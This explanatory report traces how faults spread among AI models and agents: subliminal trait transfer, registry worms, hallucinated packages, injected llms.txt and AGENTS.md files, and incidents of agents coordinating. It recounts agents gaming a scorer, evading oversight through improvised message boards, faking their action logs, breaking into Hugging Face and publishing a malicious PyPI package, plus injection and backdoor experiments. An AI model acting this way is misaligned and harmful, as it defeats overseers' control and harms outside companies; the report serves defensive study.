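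The student's steps pointed slightly towards better digit recognition 78% of the time. The average alignment was tiny (a cosine of 0.0075, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction), but its effect accumulated over the steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that pointed towards better digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. They could do this only because they knew which trait to look for. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) reached a similar explanation in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, which analyses the same kind of network in more detail. They also found that transfer required teacher and student to start from the same weights.

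*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific account for language models, which are much larger. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a roughly constant direction. This shift makes the teacher talk about cats, but it also happens to change which numbers the teacher tends to produce. A student trained on those numbers learns to reproduce the shift, because that is an efficient way to match the numbers, and so it also acquires the liking for cats. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher while it was producing numbers, its students acquired almost none of the trait.

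The side effects are accidents of a particular model, so a different model should have different ones. Blank and colleagues found that adding the shift for a trait helped a model predict numbers from a teacher made from the same model. But shifts from another model, OLMo, made predictions of Qwen's numbers worse. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also supports the idea. Adding the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student gave them more accidental structure in common, and transfer became stronger.

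### Transfer between unrelated models

In early tests, traits mostly did not pass between unrelated models, as the theory would suggest. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher to count letters and had it answer unrelated questions. A Qwen student trained on those answers raised its letter-counting score from 27% to as much as 60%. A student based on Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5%, about the same as before, even though it could reach 81% when trained on the task directly.

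Cloud and colleagues' argument shows that a shared starting point makes transfer likely. Neither that argument nor a handful of failed transfers shows that transfer is impossible without one, so a model with a different ancestor can't be assumed safe.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this far more thoroughly. They used families of small models that let them vary one aspect of ancestry at a time. A language model starts with random weights, called its initialisation, and then learns from a huge body of text in some order. Some versions of the Pythia model share an initialisation but saw the text in a different order, while others differ in both. The researchers trained teacher models to prefer an animal, had them write lists of numbers, and then trained student models on those lists.

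Training on any list of numbers can slightly shift a model's preferences, so Tang and colleagues also trained control students on numbers from models without the preference. A run counts as an "exceedance" if the student gives the favoured animal a higher probability than every control student. If the controls give "elephant" probabilities from 0% to 3%, for example, a student at 4% counts but one at 2.9% does not. This is a demanding test for any single run, and it can detect an effect that occurs in only a minority of runs and would disappear in an average.

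| Teacher and student | Runs that exceeded every control | Median gain among those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initialisation, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initialisation, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initialisation and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 |

When both initialisation and data order differed, the student exceeded every control in 5,010 runs, about a fifth of the total for that condition. Tang and colleagues estimated how many runs would do so by chance by repeatedly shuffling which students counted as controls, and only 5% of the shuffles gave more than 586. The transfer is therefore real, but it is usually very small. Among the runs that exceeded every control, the median gain was 0.8 points, though the largest was 61.

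The percentages come from a sweep across many training settings, so they don't estimate how often a company's distillation would go wrong. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required so much training that the student became worse at language in general. The models are also small base models, which predict text but haven't been trained as assistants. Most of the detailed experiments use a Pythia model with 160 million weights, and nearly all the traits are preferences for animals. Harmful behaviour in a large commercial model may transfer more easily or less easily.

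It is also unclear which part of a shared ancestry matters. In Pythia, a shared initialisation seems to help, with 47% of runs exceeding the controls against 19% without it. In the OLMo family, where the models learned from different text, it made no difference, and 37% of runs exceeded the controls either way. Only pairs made from the same OLMo model exceeded the controls more often, in 86% of runs, with a median gain of 9.6 points.

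A larger model gave similar results. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a Qwen model that was instructed to love cats and wrote a million number lists. A Qwen student trained on those lists named the cat in 57–80% of its answers. A Llama student named it in only a few percent, but that is hard to dismiss because it had never named the cat in 1,000 answers before training. The same paper cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between model families through ordinary prose. Prose has room for hints that number lists lack, and most training data is prose, so early failures to pass traits between families through numbers may have made separate ancestry look safer than it is.

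Tang and colleagues also tried a form of distillation in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next word. With this method, a preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and pairs made from the same model had no consistent advantage. The signal was less hidden than in the number lists, because the teacher's probabilities include one for the word "bear" even if the text never mentions bears. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely words, removing animal names from the comparison sharply reduced transfer, and almost eliminated it between two Pythia models of different sizes.

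Transfer is therefore stronger and more frequent between closely related models, but it can also happen between unrelated ones. If C's new model has an unrelated ancestor but was trained on text written by A's model, it deserves less suspicion than a fine-tuned copy of A's model, but more than a model with no such link. Telling these cases apart may require tests for common descent, because a model's name often doesn't reveal its ancestry.

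Traits can also pass more easily in one direction than the other. In the bear experiments, the smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion weights, but acquired little from any of them. Tang and colleagues found that a model's ability to pass on traits develops at a different point in its original training than its ability to pick them up. A model that doesn't pick up its own teacher's trait may still pass that trait to others, so a test that finds no transfer within one family is poor evidence that the model's output is safe for other models.

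### When the trait does not show, or changes

A student can also carry a trait that doesn't appear in tests. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect in a Qwen model weakened or vanished when the system prompt used in testing differed from the one used in training. A developer who tests a student under one prompt may therefore miss a trait that a deployer later brings out with a prompt closer to the training one.

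The title of that paper refers to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. Blank and colleagues also saw subliminal learning only with this method. But Tang and colleagues produced it in Pythia by ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, so avoiding LoRA is not a reliable defence.

A student's failure to acquire a trait doesn't show that its training data are clean, either. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes a way to search for the instruction that best explains a set of number lists. For lists from teachers with a preference for a particular animal, 18 of 20 searches produced an instruction that named the animal. The method sometimes worked even on lists that had no effect on students. Some students did acquire the trait when Hu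 and colleagues trained them differently, for example by adjusting only the part of the model that turns words into numbers.

A student may not acquire exactly the trait its teacher had. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers a favourite colour, animal or city and measured how much each of 30 possible answers gained in probability after a student trained on the teacher's output. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise its student's preference for green more than for emerald. The teacher's favourite gained the most in 222 of 900 cases, compared with about 30 expected by chance. In the other 678, a different answer gained more, but the answers that gained tended to be similar to the favourite. All of these students came from the same model as their teachers, so it is not known whether traits change more between unrelated models.

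A student model can even fail to inherit its teacher's attitude towards a subject. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers generated by a teacher that hated cats, and the students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of their answers. The figure was 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. The students had apparently learned that cats were important, but not to dislike them. This did not happen with every trait. Students of a teacher that hated the colour crimson named it as their favourite 3% of the time, compared with 65% for students of a teacher that loved it.

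Nobody has shown that faults in payment agents drift in this way. If they do, a student of A's model might handle emails about bank details correctly but accept a forged delivery note, or it might learn to favour a supplier that its teacher treats as suspicious. A test that repeats only the email that fooled A would miss both faults.

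## How does a fault spread through shared code, tools and instructions?

Agents on unrelated models can still fail together if they share other software. Suppose A and B, the purchasing agents that run the same code at different firms, both check account numbers with a free package of ready-made code that a volunteer maintains. If someone takes over the volunteer's account and publishes an altered version, both agents may install it at their next update, even if the firms have never dealt with each other or heard of the volunteer.

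Programmers get most such packages from public registries, mainly npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Each package may require others, which require more, so a firm that picks ten packages can end up with hundreds. An npm package can also contain a script that runs during installation, before anyone has used the package.

### Worms in the registry

A worm is malicious software that spreads by itself. The worm Shai-Hulud, which appeared on npm in September 2025, stole the credentials a developer used to publish packages, added itself to every package those credentials covered, and published the infected packages as updates, according to Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud*. Anyone who installed one of these updates could become the next source of infection.

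On 11 May 2026 a new version, Mini Shai-Hulud, infected TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) summarises the maintainers' account. The attacker planted a malicious file in storage that the project's automated release system reused. That system published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, although the attacker had stolen no npm credentials. Outside researchers noticed after about 20 minutes. The maintainers admitted that detection could have taken far longer if the malware had not accidentally broken the project's tests.

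The worm soon reached packages linked to Mistral AI and other companies, and its source code appeared online the next day. On 19 May attackers published 639 versions of 323 packages in one hour, according to TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Hulud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages*. SC Media puts the first wave at more than 170 packages with over 518 million combined downloads. The download count measures how popular the packages were, and the number of machines the worm infected is unknown.

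Microsoft (2026) reported that in June a variant called Miasma infected more than 90 versions of 32 packages from the software company Red Hat. Three of the packages have names ending in "mcp", apparently after the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. The damage at Red Hat seems to have been small. According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), the company released no new version of the affected web console during the attack, and customers did not need to do anything. Miasma also got into Microsoft's projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, which disabled 73 of them. The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* cites a report that GitHub contained the attack within 105 seconds, but adds that the effect on people who used those projects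 was unclear.

In August, a later variant called ChainDrop infected over 1,300 packages, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. In September, four npm releases contained a Shai-Hulud payload that researchers had already documented. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that npm's malware scanning missed it.

These worms didn't need an AI agent to spread and worked just as well on a human programmer's laptop, but attackers have started using agents to hide them. Mini Shai-Hulud added a command to the settings of the coding agent Claude Code, which runs it automatically during a session. Uninstalling the package doesn't remove the command, according to Akamai. An earlier worm, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools*, connected several AI assistants to a rogue tool server. Hidden instructions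 then told the assistants to collect keys and passwords quietly. A deployer looking for suspicious programs might have seen only an assistant reading files, as it normally does.

### What agents add

A coding agent may choose and install a package within seconds, whereas a human programmer usually has some idea of which packages other people trust. Language models also sometimes invent package names, and an attacker can register one of these names and wait for agents to request it.

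Different models also invent the same package names. *5 AI Coding Tools Invented the Same 127 Fake Packages* (2026), a security company's summary of research published in July, reports that five models all produced the same 127 names for packages that don't exist. In April, 53 of those names were still free for anyone to register. Using several companies' models gives little protection against this, because one malicious registration could affect users of all five.

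An invented package name can also spread by copying. In January 2026 the security researcher Charlie Eriksen registered a package name that a language model had made up. Eriksen reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that 237 GitHub projects already contained instructions for agents to install it. The name had spread in skill files, which are written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. People had copied these files from project to project, and someone had translated one into Japanese, but nobody had checked whether the package existed. Eriksen's package still got downloads even though it was empty.

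Skill files can carry deliberate attacks too. Reid and colleagues cite experiments by Qu and colleagues in which instructions hidden in skill documentation regularly got past the defences of four major agent frameworks.

### Documentation as a set of orders

Many companies now publish a file called llms.txt to help AI agents navigate their websites. Researchers at an Israeli startup looked at 6,214 websites of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, and found 8,265 such files. Schneier reports in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* that 120 of the files, each on a different site, pointed to packages or web domains that nobody had registered.

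The researchers registered a few of the unclaimed names and published harmless packages that sent them a signal when a machine ran the code. The first signal came within an hour, from inside a Fortune 500 company. Several dozen more followed, and the Bosnian news site Mondo reports that the agents responsible included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. One company, Clerk, had a command in its file that named an unregistered package. A stranger registered the name and used it to distribute malware. Clerk has since fixed the file, but it is not known whether the malware infected any machines.

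The experiment shows that agents in large companies install packages because of what they read on a web page. We can't tell from it how often this happens, because we don't know how many agents read the same pages and installed nothing.

About 2% of the websites had a dangerous file, in most cases probably because the company had published wrong instructions and not because anyone had attacked it. Signatures would not catch such mistakes, since Clerk could have validly signed its own mistaken file. They would still help agents detect tampering. webhosting.today (2026) found llms.txt files on 110 of 589 hosting-industry websites, and none had a signature or checksum that would let an agent do this.

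### Agents as publishers

Agents also add tools to registries for other agents to use. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute on tools that agents can call through MCP. The share of these tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. Most of them are presumably harmless, but if coding agents on the same model write many of them, the tools may contain the same mistakes. An agent that uses the tools would then be exposed to those mistakes even if it runs on a different model.

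Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during security testing. In one, Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to attack a fictional target. It found setup instructions that called for a nonexistent package, and published a malicious package on the real PyPI. The AI Incident Database (2026) records that the package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

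One of those systems belonged to a security company that routinely installs Python packages to scan them for malware (Willison, 2026). The package stole credentials from the scanner, and Claude used them to get further into the company's infrastructure. Other automated scanners identified the package and got it removed from PyPI, which kept it from reaching many more companies.

This involved a single agent in a badly contained test, and there is no sign that the package made other agents publish packages of their own. But the 15 systems' only connection to the test or to one another was that they installed software from the same public registry.

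### Why vetting one's own agent is not enough

Carefully vetting an agent doesn't help much when the fault is in something the deployer neither owns nor controls. A deployer who tests an agent on Monday tests it with that day's packages, tools and documentation. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account on Tuesday, the agent may behave exactly as it did in the test and still install the malware. The hijacked tool server that Reid and colleagues describe can also keep returning correct data alongside its planted instructions, so the deployer sees no drop in quality.

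Instruction files inside a project have the same weakness. Coding agents read a file, often called AGENTS.md, that explains how the project's programmers like things done, and they trust its contents. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a malicious library, built by the company's security testers, that rewrote this file whenever it detected OpenAI's Codex. When a developer asked Codex to change a greeting in a small program, Codex followed the rewritten file and added a five-minute delay. It also left a comment asking any AI that summarised the change not to mention the delay. The testers had turned off Codex's internet access, but this didn't prevent the attack because the library was already part of the project.

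OpenAI replied that the attack does not significantly increase the risk, since anyone who can get a malicious library into a project can already run code there. That is true of the initial break-in, but the agent makes the clean-up harder. It wrote the delay into the developer's own program, so deleting the library would leave the delay in place, and a reviewer who relied on an AI summary might never see it.

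Vetting may also miss a backdoor in the model itself. Reid and colleagues cite experiments by Boisvert and colleagues, who planted one by poisoning a small fraction of the examples used to fine-tune agents. The backdoor survived later training and caused the agents to leak confidential information with a success rate above 80%.

There is still good reason to vet an agent, above all to find out what it can do if something misleads it.

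### What each remedy leaves behind

Most remedies for a bad package stop new infections. They do much less for an agent that installed the package yesterday.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves in an agent that already took in the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Pin versions (install only a named version) | Automatic installation of a bad update | Everything, and it can keep a bad version in place |
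| Wait before installing new releases | Infection by releases that others quickly find to be malicious | Everything |
| Check signatures | Installation of packages that did not come from the publisher's release system | Everything |
| Remove the package from the registry | New downloads from that registry | Installed and stored copies, altered settings |
| Rotate credentials (cancel and replace them) | Further use of stolen credentials | The malware, altered settings, anything the thief copied |
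| Rebuild the machine from a clean copy | Further activity by malware on that machine | Planted instructions in memory or project files kept elsewhere |

In the TanStack attack, the first malicious versions appeared at 19:20, and the software company Grafana Labs had run the malware by 19:21, according to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026). The attack was discovered within 20 minutes, which was too late for Grafana. A rule against installing releases less than a day old would have kept the malware out. OpenAI was still introducing a setting of this kind when the worm infected two employees' devices that did not yet have it, according to *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026).

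Waiting works only if somebody else finds the problem in the meantime. Waiting worked in May, partly because the malware broke some tests, but it would do little against a malicious package that does nothing harmful for a month. Deployers who wait also get security fixes later. Pinning has a similar drawback, because B's owner may stay on a faulty version long after the maintainer has fixed it.

Signatures did not stop either worm. These signatures show that a package came from a particular project's release system, and the attackers had got the release systems to publish for them. Akamai notes that the TanStack packages passed the usual provenance checks, and Microsoft found authentic signatures on the infected Red Hat packages. Signing still helps against an impostor who uploads a package from somewhere else. Reid and colleagues recommend it for agents' tools, along with vetting by registries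 and a way to withdraw a tool from agents already using it.

Removing a package from a registry doesn't remove copies already installed, and it can be slow. According to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*, TanStack's maintainers marked the bad versions as unsafe within an hour, but npm deleted the files only later that evening. Devtake attributes the delay partly to an npm rule against withdrawing versions that other packages depend on. The rule is meant to stop one maintainer from breaking thousands of other people's programs, but during an attack it also keeps malware available.

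Replacing every exposed credential after a theft is essential but surprisingly hard. Grafana Labs replaced the credentials it believed the worm had taken, but missed one. Three days later an intruder used that credential to copy all the company's code, then demanded a ransom, which Grafana refused to pay. The company took until late on 17 May, six days after the infection, to confirm that it had cancelled or replaced every credential the intruder might have reached. It found no sign that anyone had altered its code or entered customers' production systems.

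Replacing a stolen credential can even cause more damage. Akamai reports that Mini Shai-Hulud left a program running in the background that would erase the user's files if someone cancelled the stolen credential, so it is safer to isolate the machine before replacing anything. Appwrite advises developers to do that, then replace the credentials from a different, clean machine, delete stored copies of packages and rebuild the affected systems.

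Agents need cleaning that this advice doesn't cover. Suppose the altered package gave A a false report that a fraudster's account had passed every check, and A saved this in its long-term memory. If the manufacturer removes the package, replaces the credentials and rebuilds the machine, but then reconnects the old memory, A may still pay the fraudster. Someone has to check the agent's memory, its instruction files, its list of connected tools and any code it wrote after the infection, or restore them all from copies made before it. Deployers therefore need to know when the infection happened and to have kept earlier copies.

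Shared skill libraries have a milder version of the same problem. An agent may work around a faulty skill and finish its task, but the skill stays in the library for the next agent. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) proposes regular maintenance, using records of past failures to repair faulty skills, retire useless ones and merge duplicates. With a library of 200 skills, the system completed 79.5% of simulated household tasks, 8.8 percentage points more than the best alternative tested. When it was used only to clean the library for agents that search for skills in the ordinary way, the gain was 0.68 to 2.90 points, so much of the larger improvement probably came from the system's own planning. *SkillOps* does not test the system against malicious skills.

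Such maintenance also can't repair copies that people have already taken elsewhere, as they did with Eriksen's 237 projects, and finding those copies is a separate problem. Merging duplicates makes the next repair easier because only one version needs fixing, but a fault in that version then affects every agent that used to rely on one of the others.

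## How does misbehaviour spread among agents that work side by side?

Packages and web pages can carry a fault between agents whose deployers have never met. Agents with the same deployer have many more ways to affect each other. A and D, the two purchasing agents at one manufacturer, share a supplier list. They may also share a memory and a password for the accounts system, and they may send each other messages.

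A file or memory outlasts the agent that wrote to it, so another agent may act on a note days after its writer was switched off. Messages are faster and can carry instructions as well as facts. Shared goals can also help misbehaviour spread. If a deployer gives fifty agents the same kind of test, a cheating method found by one is useful to the other 49.

Agents can also create a channel that their deployer never intended. OpenAI's agents did this in 2026 and used it to attack another company.

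### The attack on Hugging Face

ExploitGym tests hacking ability by giving each agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to obtain a secret string called a flag. In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on such tasks, each in its own sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). The agents had no direct internet access and no permitted way to contact one another, but they all fetched software from the same internal package server, which ran Artifactory.

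OpenAI has published a technical report on what the agents did with this server. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give an independent account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, based on six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for the safety group Redwood Research.

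On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note on the package server asking anyone who had the file to upload it. The next day other agents found notes like this and began adding their own. By 26 May some agents had used a weakness in the server to reach the internet, helped in part by information from the notes.

On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the alert to agents that were using the server as a message board, but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the server down. OpenAI replaced it, which wiped the messages, and blocked the route the agents had used to gain control. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realise how significant the communication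 between agents was. Testing resumed on 7 July.

By the next day, agents had found another way to leave messages, using the names of folders on the new server. The board most of them came to use began when an agent with an impossible task posted to ask for ideas. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. They soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything.

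As Wijk and colleagues understand it, submitting that flag would have earned full marks. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and believed that a scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI was not running such a check, yet much of what the agents did afterwards was an attempt to get around it.

On 9 July the agent that had started the board handed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent began assigning work to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received assignments that traced back to it. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their chance of passing, so that the rest could learn about the scorer.

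On 10 July an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, exposed on the internet. It posted them to the board. Many agents treated Hugging Face as a possible source of records showing how the scorer worked. Early the next morning the same agent found that a specially made data file caused Hugging Face's servers to reveal internal information. Another agent repeated this and posted its method, and hundreds switched to the attack. By the afternoon agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's systems. They eventually ran code on 41 of its production workers, which process data for the site, and downloaded four private code repositories.

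About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The attack had already faded when Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, because many of them, including the main coordinators, had stopped running early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably stopped them. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July.

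### Passed along, or the same reaction many times?

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. These shares don't by themselves show that agents on the internal model were more likely to join, because OpenAI may have started more agents on that model. If it started 19 for every one on GPT-5.6 Sol, agents on the two models joined at the same rate.

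Much of the behaviour does look like copies of one model reacting in the same way. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. This 22% of the tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to take part. Apparently, copies of a very persistent model kept probing when they reached a dead end, and the package server was one of the few things they could reach.

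Several agents also had the same idea separately. When the founder of the main message board thought of using folder names, it didn't know that a smaller board was already running on the new server. Two agents independently invented personal inboxes about five hours apart.

The internal model's training may explain some of this. Part of that training took place while the first message board was in use, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels in some cases. The common-cause failure in July may therefore have begun as transmission in May. Agents passed notes to each other, training made note-passing more likely, and every copy of the finished model started with the same tendency.

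Particular discoveries clearly passed from agent to agent. One agent found the Hugging Face credentials, and others used them. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack before an agent confirmed the data-file trick, and more than 90% were soon afterwards. A few agents worked out how to fake the record of their own actions and shared the method. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contain faked entries, though the ones investigators found were small tests. The inboxes also spread by copying. A third agent looked at one, noted that it was a new convention and made its own.

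Discoveries also passed between models. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent read protected data using a credential from the board. On 19 July, agents on a different internal model found code and key material that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator control. Most of the agents behind the attack had stopped a week before, but this material was still on the server.

The agents' reasons for joining are harder to determine. Wijk and colleagues had a model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several labels for each. The model labelled 97 as seeking information about the scorer, 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as trying to help other agents. Most therefore had a reason that any copy with an impossible task might have had, but they learned from the board that they could look on Hugging Face.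 Some also took encouragement from the others. One noted that the attack was outside the task's scope, but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, produced these labels, and the investigators did not have time to check them closely. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Using one agent to judge related agents is awkward, but the investigators could not have read so many transcripts by hand in the time available.

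The 90% figure also needs care, because the agents on the board were not a random sample. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Only a small fraction of the agents that OpenAI started ever found it, and those that did may have needed little persuasion.

A controlled experiment could separate the two explanations by giving copies of the same model the same impossible tasks and letting only some copies use a message board. I suspect many of the isolated copies would still cheat but very few would get into Hugging Face, since the attack combined discoveries by several agents. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone. However, Anderson cites results from Anthropic in which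 coordinated agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as independent ones did with the same amount of text to read and write. He argues that coordination probably matters more in a real attack, where speed counts and one agent's finding can help another.

None of the agents alerted a human. A search of the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. The model was capable of objecting, since one agent refused to join the attack and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering. But 1,200 agents on two models gave OpenAI far less protection than 1,200 independent witnesses would have. Anderson concludes that the model monitoring a group of agents should come from a different family.

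### When the test is what agents share

The deployer's choices mattered as well as the model. For these tests, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses in its products, because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability. It later tested how often a model tried to break into systems outside its task. OpenAI reports that, in preliminary experiments, the rate with Codex's instructions and surrounding software could be less than 1% of the rate with a plainer set-up. A fault that appears in every copy of a model under one deployer may therefore be rare under another.

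Agents running on an Anthropic model have also coordinated without permission, so the behaviour is evidently not limited to OpenAI's models. Anderson recounts a case that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in August. During AISI's security tests, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs, and used accounts that other agents had created. Anthropic may train its models to work in groups much as OpenAI does, which would give both companies' models the same tendency without their sharing an earlier model.

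According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI has said that incidents involving AISI and the testing contractor Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face attack. Separate incidents can still have a common cause. Suppose a contractor tests models from two developers in the same environment, and a mistake in its network settings lets both reach the internet. If both models then break into outside companies, neither has influenced the other, and the models need not be related. The contractor should fix the network setting first. Each developer would still want to know why its model attacked a real company once it had internet access, but the other developer's incident would do little to explain that.

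For the same reason, a successful escape in one such test should raise more suspicion about other models in that environment than about the same model in a well-isolated one. Purchasing agent C is the reverse case, since it shares a model with A but not a workplace.

### Instructions that spread themselves

Other researchers have deliberately planted ideas or instructions among agents. This makes it easier to see how far these spread than on the message board, which nobody designed as an experiment.

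*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that lead the agents that adopt them to pass them on. In one of its two settings, six agents worked on a coding project with shared files and direct messages. Five began with ordinary instructions. The sixth was told to hold a belief and spread it, and could only send messages. As the belief, the researchers tried concern for whales, concern for AI welfare, the supremacy of one country, and the supremacy of AI over humans. They had a model repeatedly rewrite the sixth agent's instructions based on how well the belief spread under each version.

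Every agent kept a memory file. At the end of a run, the researchers told the agents that they were about to lose everything else in their working context and gave them one more turn to write in the file. Another model then scored each file from 0 to 3. An agent counted as infected only if its file scored 3, meaning it clearly argued for the belief. This strict measure excludes agents that merely discussed whales, but it can miss an agent that spreads an idea without writing it down. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 did not record the AI-welfare belief, which the researchers attributed mainly to its limited abilities.

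The belief in AI supremacy spread among agents on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash. In one run the agents abandoned their coding task and began to probe the cloud system that hosted them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were immune to this belief. (Most of the researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and Anthropic makes two of those three models.)

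Agents that resisted one idea could still adopt another. A team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents took up the cause of whales and started a project to preserve whale sounds. Harmless beliefs generally spread more easily than harmful ones, and agents with no task or identity of their own were more susceptible.

In one version, the infected agent could message only one other agent, which could message all the rest. Far fewer agents adopted the belief in this layout, because it usually didn't spread past the second agent. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions stopped almost all infection. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

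It is less clear that a warning would have stopped the agents in the Hugging Face attack. An agent working on a spreadsheet gains nothing from believing in AI supremacy, but the message board offered the agents in the attack help with the problem they were stuck on. Many of them also already knew that what they were doing was not allowed.

The second setting was a chain of agents that met briefly, exchanged messages and then had their contexts wiped. An idea could survive the wipe if an agent had copied it into a memory or configuration file.

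Ideas may also spread without open persuasion. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, *Thought Virus*, by Weckbecker and colleagues (2026), studies how one agent can shift the dispositions of agents it interacts with when neither notices. The method draws on subliminal learning, in which models trained on lists of numbers picked up a preference for owls. Anderson expects such influence to be much harder to filter or monitor than an openly stated idea. If it depends on shared ancestry, as subliminal learning does, it should be strongest between agents running on the same model or closely related ones.

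Much simpler instructions can spread among agents that are unprepared for them. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) reports attacks on a live internal platform where more than 100 agents acted for different people. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5-class models, and had weeks of conversation history. In one test, the researchers sent a single agent a message telling it to disclose its owner's private data and forward the instructions to another agent. All six agents in the test group complied. Each passed the message to one other agent, which was just enough to keep it circulating. This continued for over twelve minutes and used more than 100 model calls, charged to the agents' owners. The agents stopped only when they reached their action limits.

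In another test, an attacker persuaded one agent to post a false accusation against another. The post attracted 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted it. Some agents invented evidence to support the accusation. One objected that the discussion was a witch hunt and received more downvotes than upvotes. The platform's voting system was meant to help agents judge one another's reliability, but it made the false claim look better supported.

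Microsoft Research also saw a small fraction of agents adopt security habits that limited how far attacks spread. A limit on actions works even without such habits, because it doesn't require an agent to recognise the attack. Such a limit would have helped less with the Hugging Face credentials, which only had to appear on the board once.

### Whom agents trust

Agents on a message board have to decide whether a message comes from its supposed sender. In July any agent could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. Wijk and colleagues counted 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. They also found an agent that seemed to trust a signature without checking it.

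An agent that checks a claim can still be fooled if the attacker controls the accounts it checks with. In a third test by Microsoft Research, three accounts belonging to one attacker contacted an agent about an invented audit. Each named the other two as independent auditors who could confirm the story. Many agents handed over information about their private conversations.

Agents may also give extra trust to others that appear to run on a related model. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* using orchestrators, agents that divide a job among subagents and decide whose advice to follow. Each orchestrator had four subagents. Three served the user, while the fourth ignored a danger in the task, followed an attacker's plan or tried to gain authority. The researchers could change the model, family or capability level that a subagent displayed without changing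 the model it ran on.

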